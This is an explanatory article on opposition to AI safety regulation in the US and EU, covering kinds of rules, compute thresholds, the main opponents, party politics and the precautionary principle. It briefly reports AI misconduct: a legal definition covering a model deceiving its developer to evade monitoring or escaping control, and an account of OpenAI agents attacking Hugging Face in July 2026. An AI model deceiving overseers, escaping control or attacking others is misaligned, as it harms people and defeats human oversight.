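# Political opposition to AI safety regulation and the turn to deregulation

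## What is an AI safety rule, and what does opposing one involve?

An AI safety rule is a legal duty on the people who develop or use artificial intelligence, meant to prevent serious harm. It may require a company to test a model before release, report accidents, hire an outside auditor or shut a system down. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) had statutes of this kind for the most capable general-purpose models. Congress had several bills before it but had enacted none. Since 2023, a changing coalition of companies, investors, officials and thinkers has worked to stop, delay, weaken or override such rules.

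Safety rules, as defined here, are legal requirements, so they exclude voluntary arrangements that a company can abandon. The main AI developers already publish their own safety policies voluntarily, and a White House order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. Opponents of regulation often offer such arrangements as a substitute for safety rules.

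### The kinds of rule, from lightest to heaviest

The lightest kind of rule requires a developer to publish how it handles danger. One example is California's law, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) from theft. The company, not the state, sets the danger level and chooses the safeguards, but it can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own plan or misleads the public about it.

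Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois ordinarily allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal one. In California, all but one of the reportable events require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury, and so does loss of control over the model. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

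Whistleblower protections bar developers from silencing or punishing employees who report danger. California's special protection covers staff whose job is to manage such risks, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

An audit rule makes the developer pay an outsider to check its compliance. Illinois was the first state to adopt one, in an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The annual audits begin in 2028. The bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and bars the developer from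 tying the fee to the findings. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own plan required, not whether the plan was good. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require licensed auditors to judge the plan as well, every six months.

Liability makes a developer pay compensation after its model has caused harm. It doesn't require tests or documents, but the risk of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to be careful. Its place in this ranking is debatable, because it costs a careful firm little until something goes wrong and may then cost far more than any fine. Governments can also offer protection from liability as an incentive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that developers who volunteer for certification by government-authorized private bodies be protected from lawsuits over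 their customers' misuse of a model.

Licensing, or approval before release, forbids a developer to put a model on the market until a public authority agrees. No US law does this for AI models. The closest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model with alarming results. The department would later make a recommendation on whether to adopt true licensing.

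A ban forbids the activity itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill introduced in September 2026, proposes to outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the prohibition could face up to 20 years in prison.

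Lawyers sort these duties by timing as well as by weight. *Ex ante* rules, such as testing and licensing requirements, apply before harm occurs, while *ex post* rules, such as liability enforced through lawsuits, apply afterward. California's fine for departing from a published safety plan is ex ante, since the state can impose it even if nobody has been hurt. Incident reporting has elements of both, because a report follows one accident and may prevent the next. Two broader attitudes roughly correspond to these two kinds of rule. A precautionary approach favors rules that apply before anyone has suffered or proved a harm, while supporters of "permissionless innovation" would allow new technology by default and deal with harms as they appear.

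### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Most of the duties above fall on developers of "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models of their time. That set changes with every major release, so a statute needs a firmer cutoff, which legislators have mostly based on computing power.

Training a model means adjusting its weights repeatedly until its output improves, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares "compute" to, roughly, the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. The two thresholds that matter most are 10^25, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26, which is ten times as many.

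The number of operations used to train a language model is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2, a 2024 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. A model trained with that much computation is at three times the European threshold of 10^25, so the law presumes that it has the "high impact capabilities" that mark a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Insurance Journal (2025) lists the developer's duties as evaluating the model, attacking it in tests, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and guarding against theft. The developer may rebut the presumption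 by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The same model reaches only 30% of California's threshold of 10^26, so the state's frontier duties do not apply to it. New York uses the same threshold as California in a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois)? |
|---|---|---|---|
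| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Compute thresholds have practical advantages. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that, for a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to define and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. A company can also work out before training whether the law will cover it. This is harder for outsiders to determine, because many developers do not publish the figure. When Epoch AI has to infer it from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model close to a threshold on the wrong side.

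Some laws add a revenue test, because a young company or a university using borrowed chips could in principle train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have no staff to handle compliance. California reserves its heaviest duties for "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish a basic report on each model and report incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base the whole system on this idea, regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses.

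Critics of compute thresholds have two main complaints. The first is that a threshold meant for a handful of models will come to cover many. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The revenue test somewhat weakens this complaint, since more models above the threshold need not mean more companies with revenue above $500 million.

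The second complaint is harder to answer because, as Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training. They can distill a large model into a small one that keeps much of its behavior. Newer "reasoning" models also use much of their computing power when they answer a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. A dangerous model from a small firm could fall outside both tests. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

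Defenders reply that the threshold was never meant to measure danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but recommends it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. It rejects using compute to decide what may go ahead. On that view, an outdated threshold should be changed. The European Commission can do this itself, while California's Department of Technology can only send the legislature a recommendation each year, starting in 2027.

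### Catastrophic risk and other harms

The frontier laws cover a small class of disasters. In California, a "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

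Rules on discrimination, privacy, children's use of chatbots and copyright belong to a different body of law. Many of them govern how people use a system, regardless of who built it. An employer can break a discrimination law by screening job applicants with software far simpler than a frontier model. The two bodies of law overlap in places. The EU's AI Act, for example, also requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt copyright policies.

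People often support one group of rules but not the other. Someone who thinks that talk of AI-made pandemics is speculation may still want strict limits on chatbots for teenagers, and someone who fears such a pandemic may regard discrimination paperwork as a distraction. This can make a vote on "AI regulation" hard to interpret. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip out a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have covered not only frontier models but many kinds of AI systems and automated decisions. A senator could reject it to protect any one of the state rules it covered, so the vote is weak evidence of support for catastrophic-risk rules in particular.

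### The forms of deregulation

The simplest way to remove a rule is to repeal it, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A government can also keep a rule's text but delay the date it starts to apply, as the EU has done with parts of its AI Act.

Narrowing a rule leaves it in place but reduces what it covers, which can be both a concession to opponents and a sensible fix. In March 2026, New York amended its law to define a "large" developer by revenue instead of computing costs, which reduced the number of firms subject to the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also brought New York's law into line with California's, which may spare companies some duplicate work.

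Non-enforcement is harder to see from outside. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's law, so if the attorney general never brought a case, no one would be penalized. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models specifically, and would set national duties instead. The failed moratorium of 2025 would have restrained the states without comparable federal duties. A legislature can also decline to act, which leaves no repeal or vote for its members to explain.

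### Four kinds of objection

People who oppose a safety bill may object to any rule of its kind, to its design, to its timing, or to the level of government proposing it. The distinction matters because evidence that would answer one objection is often irrelevant to another. The underlying objection can be hard to identify. Someone who opposes all AI-specific rules has good reason to criticize a bill's design in public, since a complaint about a flawed clause persuades more legislators than a complaint about regulation itself. How the objector responds when the clause is changed is better evidence of their position than their original speech.

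People who oppose having any AI safety rule at all believe that existing law, competition and developers' own interest will control the risks, or that a new regulator would do more damage than the technology, so a better-drafted rule cannot answer their objection.

A design objection accepts a rule's aim but disputes how the rule pursues it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California safety bill in 2024, he asked whether a law should cover models based on their cost and computing power or on their actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answered that thresholds are the best available way to keep the burden of regulation off everyone below them. Both sides could support a safety law, and Newsom signed one a year later.

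Some opponents object to the timing of AI safety rules, arguing that nobody yet knows enough to write good ones. Existing laws partly reflect this concern. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. Opponents who say "not yet" should be able to say what evidence would be enough, and whether anyone would collect it without a reporting duty.

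The last objection is about which level of government should regulate. Sexton argues that only the federal government can guarantee a single, current standard for products that cross every state border. A person who agrees may oppose a state bill but favor the same duties in a federal one. Others want to keep the power with the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". A national safety law that overrides the states can therefore lose votes from people who want no such law and from people who want a stricter one in their own state.

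## Who opposes AI safety rules, and what do they want instead?

Few organized opponents of AI safety rules want no law at all. Most would punish people who use AI to cause harm, or let victims sue, and leave companies free to build models as they see fit. Many would also accept a light national standard in exchange for an end to state laws. The opponents' financial interests help explain which rules each group fights hardest, but don't settle whether the opponents are right.

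### Investors and accelerationists

The best-known investor in the coalition is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, called bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups. The firm objects partly to the staffing that compliance requires. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, told the Lawfare podcast that an impact assessment obliges a company to foresee harmful uses that may arise long after release, which takes a sizable team or the money to hire one. This objection is stronger against broad state laws on automated decisions than against the frontier laws, because California's frontier law places its heaviest duties only on large developers.

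The venture capital firm a16z also objects to regulating on the basis of speculation. In a Fortune column, *a16z partner Martin Casado*, Casado (2024) urged legislators to rely on evidence instead of "existential angst". *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) proposes regulating harmful use and leaving model development alone. The firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls for punishing harmful uses, protecting children, guarding against catastrophic cyber and national security risks, and setting a national transparency standard for AI models. Under this plan, the federal government would lead in regulating AI development, while states could still police harmful uses within their borders. The firm therefore accepts at least one kind of safety rule, a disclosure requirement, if Congress writes it.

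Andreessen Horowitz makes money when the startups it invests in grow, and legal costs slow that growth. It has also held stakes in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, so its interests extend beyond small companies. It helped fund a super PAC that set out to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

Andreessen also made a broader argument in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He listed the precautionary principle, "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". His argument leaves out the deaths that a hasty release might cause. Someone who sees even a small chance of a release causing mass deaths could accept his reasoning and still want a few weeks of testing.

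The manifesto honors two pseudonymous founders of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, as "patron saints". The movement formed on Twitter in 2022 in reaction against effective altruism, whose donors had funded much of the early work on AI risk. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the chip startup Extropic. Verdon argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to organize itself in ways that capture and use up energy. He thinks life arose from that tendency, and that markets and machine intelligence continue it. He concludes that trying to stop the process would be futile, and that an authority strong enough to try would be more dangerous than the technology.

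Even if the physics is right, a natural tendency is not necessarily good for people. In an early statement of principles, the founders disclaimed any particular loyalty to biological life, which many readers would take as a reason to slow down. Some accelerationists also want to choose which technologies to speed up. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", a program to speed up defensive technologies such as vaccines and cybersecurity ahead of others.

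By 2026 accelerationists had direct access to government. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the influence of "All-In", a podcast whose core hosts are four technology investors. Two of them, David Sacks and David Friedberg, sit on the president's science council alongside Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Enthusiasm for the White House's hands-off approach extends well beyond these men. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) describes venture capitalists and founders at a San Francisco technology festival as "ebullient" about it.

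### Meta, Nvidia and open-weight developers

Meta built its AI reputation on open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Some safety rules fit such models badly because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's machines or easily foresee what others will do after retraining them. Open-weight developers therefore want duties to fall on whoever alters or deploys a model. They fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have put heavy duties on the original developer, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Supporters of regulation argue that models should be tested before their weights are published because nobody can recall them afterward.

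Meta has become more cautious about openness. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. That month Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

Smaller open-weight developers also object to having little say in shaping the rules, a complaint that softer rules would not resolve. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House showed its 2026 framework for testing new models to selected companies before publishing it, and largely left out open-source developers.

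Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, so it gains from almost any expansion of AI. It has mainly fought export controls, which restrict whom it may sell to rather than impose safety duties on developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang has also publicly played down the dangers of AI. He resigned on November 12, 2026, amid a scandal, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the directors.

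Trade associations oppose many of the same bills. TechNet, whose members include Google and Meta, and the California Chamber of Commerce lobbied against both SB 1047 and its milder successor, SB 53. Their opposition to the milder bill suggests that their objections to state regulation went beyond the design of SB 1047. Such groups usually ask for one federal standard instead.

### The White House, the Senate and free-market institutes

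David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science council. Basu summarizes the agenda Sacks helped build as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, not catastrophic risk, as the main threat. In June 2026 Sacks warned that overregulation could lose the United States a six-to-nine-month lead over China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

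Sacks does support some rules, however. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview, reports that he opposed an industry-wide slowdown but supported some transparency and auditing standards, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. He would otherwise rely on product liability. He objects most sharply to letting the leading companies set the terms. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slowdown, Sacks replied that the companies wanted it to "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

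*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group hostile to the administration, points to Sacks's extensive AI and crypto investments and accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry. Those investments are a good reason to examine his advice closely, but his support for independent audits suggests that he doesn't resist every burden on the industry.

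Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Fox News in September 2026 that companies that believe their technology is unsafe can stop developing it and don't need anyone to force them, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). This tests the companies' sincerity, but it doesn't address the problem of stopping alone. A company that does so loses ground to competitors that continue, and its restraint does little for the public if they build the same thing.

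In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas has led the campaign for light regulation as chair of the Commerce Committee. He championed the failed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That September he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal regulations that hold back their products. Cruz will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation after Trump met AI executives in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

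Free-market institutes supplied much of the theory behind this opposition. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), and in 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. He now accepts that Congress may set a national framework, but only if it overrides state laws on frontier models. In October 2026 he said there would be "no compromise" with Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to replace Cruz as committee chair, unless she got serious about preemption. The Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, holds that existing laws cover most harms from AI, and it backed the 2025 moratorium. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that heavy rules would probably not survive the president's veto, which leaves an opening for light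 ones that address the main concerns.

### Researchers who doubt the danger, and critics who want different rules

Some prominent researchers oppose safety rules because they think an AI catastrophe is unlikely or far off. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to found a startup, AMI Labs. He argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan needed for human-level intelligence, and that greater intelligence would not make a machine want to dominate. He expects engineers to learn how to make such machines safe as they learn to build them, as they did with jet engines. He supports regulating AI products but not research or open models.

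Rapid progress has challenged LeCun's timetable, though not his claim about the motives of intelligent machines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own help with research, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). METR also found that AI could not yet contribute fully autonomously to the most important parts of training a model.

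Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and now runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes a technology from its applications. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he argues that it makes little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for all three. The comparison works well when a customer misuses a finished product, but less well when a model causes harm on its own. 凤凰网 reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents exceeded their training parameters and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. That attack is hard to describe as an application in Ng's sense.

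Another group of critics also dislikes talk of AI catastrophe but wants more regulation. When thousands of people signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on language models, published a reply. They argued that imagined future dangers drew attention away from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing social biases. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for the results. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", are also skeptical of rules built around superintelligence. A legislator who quotes such critics against a safety bill presents only half of their argument, since many of them would support tougher rules of another kind.

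### Divisions within the two parties

Touchberry (2026) writes in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that "Democrats generally favor a heavier-handed approach than Republicans", but that members of both parties are "all over the map".

Populists on the right distrust the technology companies that now have influence with the president. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts the "War Room" podcast, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri co-wrote the bill that would make developers join a federal testing program. Both men take the risk of catastrophe seriously, which puts them closer to safety advocates than to Sacks.

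Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida have focused more on children, artists and states' rights. In 2025 Blackburn negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz but abandoned it within days because it did too little to protect children and artists, then sponsored the amendment that removed it. DeSantis proposed state protections for AI users that December and opposed any federal attempt to block them. Republicans like these can defeat preemption even if they don't agree on what the states should do.

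By October 2026 some Republican leaders had also moved toward regulation. Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). He also partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would override some state laws.

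Many Democrats consider that bill a nonstarter. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs said they disliked it because of preemption, and previewed their own bill, which would create a federal standards agency and an "emergency switch" to shut models down. Cantwell called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence.

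Irwin and colleagues describe several camps among Democrats, not only moderates and progressives. Progressives favor moratoriums, worker protections and taxes. Business-friendly members prefer milder versions, such as pacing advanced development instead of banning it. Some would start by making California's and New York's disclosure requirements federal law, and others have taken up the safety lobby's demand for independent audits. Democrats have opposed particular safety bills before. In 2024, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, both California Democrats, opposed SB 1047, which another Democrat had written.

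The midterms gave Democrats majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, but the party has no common plan for AI. One party insider told Irwin that "there is no plan" and that factions are fighting one another "in the dark". *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Senate Democrats as still debating how to set guardrails. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

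### How the leading AI companies changed position

OpenAI has changed its public position most visibly. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a new agency to license the most capable models. A month later Time reported that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should regulate instead of the states. By March 2025 it was asking the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. That May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", although he had proposed something close to it two years earlier.

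OpenAI then moved partway back. Farrell (2026), in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, reported a break with the administration in June 2026. In September, Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the following month he said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Meanwhile, some of OpenAI's leaders had been backing the anti-regulation super PAC. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the company's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor and that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the group. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a staff backlash.

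Microsoft followed a similar course at first. Its president, Brad Smith, backed licensing for the most capable models in May 2023. Google was less supportive of licensing from the start and preferred to spread responsibility among existing agencies. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium on state AI laws. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the idea. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed the call for a slowdown in September 2026, though his endorsement doesn't show what Google's lobbyists will accept in a bill.

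Anthropic has been the most consistent supporter of regulation, but it has also bargained over the details. Amodei asked Congress for testing and auditing rules in July 2023. In 2024 the company tried to remove a proposed state agency from SB 1047 and to stop the state from suing before harm had occurred. After legislators adopted many of its proposed changes, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It opposed the federal moratorium in 2025 and endorsed SB 53. In 2026 it backed a pro-regulation campaign group and circulated its own draft federal bill. Amodei also said that year that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him the industry needed to slow down.

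Some companies that had counted on a hands-off White House also had second thoughts in 2026, for the more practical reason that predictable rules can suit a company better than a president's changing preferences. When the administration proposed vetting new models, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation.

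The table sets out the main objections and alternatives as they stood in early December 2026.

| Actor | Main objection | Preferred alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Duties on model development burden startups | Penalties for harmful use; a national transparency standard |
| Accelerationists | Delay costs lives, and central control is dangerous | Fast development in open markets |
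| Meta and other open-weight developers | Nobody can control copies of a published model | Duties on those who alter or deploy models |
| Nvidia | Warnings exaggerate the danger; export controls cost sales | Freer chip exports |
| Trade associations | State laws multiply and conflict | One federal standard |
| David Sacks | Approval rules and antitrust waivers would slow US firms or help them form a cartel | Product liability, independent audits and voluntary restraint |
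| Michael Kratsios | Worried companies can stop without compulsion | Voluntary restraint and existing government powers |
| Ted Cruz | Regulation holds back US companies | Waivers from federal rules; limits on state laws |
| R Street's Thierer, the Abundance Institute and Cato | Precaution blocks useful products | Existing law and a light national framework |
| Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng | Rules target the technology instead of its uses | Regulation of applications; freedom for research and open models |
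| Present-harm critics | Talk of catastrophe distracts from current abuses | Stronger rules on data, labor and discrimination |

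## Should governments act before serious harm is proved?

Many opponents of AI safety rules share Martin Casado's complaint about "existential angst." They argue that nobody has shown that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so governments shouldn't burden its developers as if somebody had. Supporters of regulation reply that the proof may come only with the catastrophe itself. Environmental lawyers have argued over this problem since the 1970s, when West Germany built its environmental policy on precaution, and much of the AI debate's vocabulary comes from them.

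### Weak and strong versions of precaution

The precautionary principle amounts to "better safe than sorry", but its official versions differ widely. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version because it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring anyone to act, and it applies only to cost-effective measures.

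A stronger version came out of a 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever wants to carry on the activity. Applied to AI, this would require a developer to show that its model was safe, instead of requiring a regulator to prove it dangerous. How hard that would be depends on what counts as proof of safety. A developer could pass a set of required tests, but nobody could prove that a general-purpose model will never do harm.

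In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle. He calls it a truism, useful mainly against people who demand unambiguous evidence of harm before accepting any rule. He also suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls on the activity itself.

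On that scale, California's frontier law, which requires published safety plans, is mostly at the disclosure stage. Sanders and Casar's bill to outlaw superintelligence is at the far end. It goes at least as far as what the lawyer Richard Stewart called the "prohibitory" version of the principle, which bans an activity whose danger is uncertain unless its proponents can show that it poses no appreciable risk. An argument against the Wingspread version therefore applies to their bill but hardly to California's law.

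### Can a government avoid every risk?

Sunstein criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he interprets as requiring regulation of any plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because inaction and regulation both carry risks, so a principle that forbids taking risks forbids both. Suppose a company has a model that could speed up drug discovery but might also help someone build a biological weapon. Releasing the model could lead to deaths, and so could holding it back. A government that applied the strong principle consistently would have to forbid both the release and the delay.

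People overlook this, according to Sunstein, because they consider only some of the risks. They feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A patient who dies because a drug arrived two years late is harder to picture than a machine out of control. The same habit can also mislead opponents of regulation, because a disaster that has never happened, such as an AI-made pandemic, is harder for legislators to picture than a struggling startup founder they have met.

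In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend a usable version of the precautionary principle. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates this with a choice between one option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

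Gardiner therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could end unacceptably.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The limits answer Sunstein's objection because the principle no longer applies to every choice. If release and delay could both end in catastrophe, no option guarantees an acceptable outcome, so a government has to decide on other grounds.

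AI easily meets some of these conditions. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, and almost everyone would find mass death unacceptable. But Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI kills people, would deny that people should care little about the gains. His objection is stronger against a ban on superintelligence, which might forfeit enormous benefits, than against a month of testing. The conditions also require the danger to be realistic, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

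Other philosophers dispute Gardiner's approach. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precautionary practices are too varied to rank from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution but bases it on people's wish to avoid risk, not on their dislike of unknown probabilities. If people may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes, some caution would remain even after scientists had measured the odds, whereas better estimates would remove caution based only on unknown probabilities.

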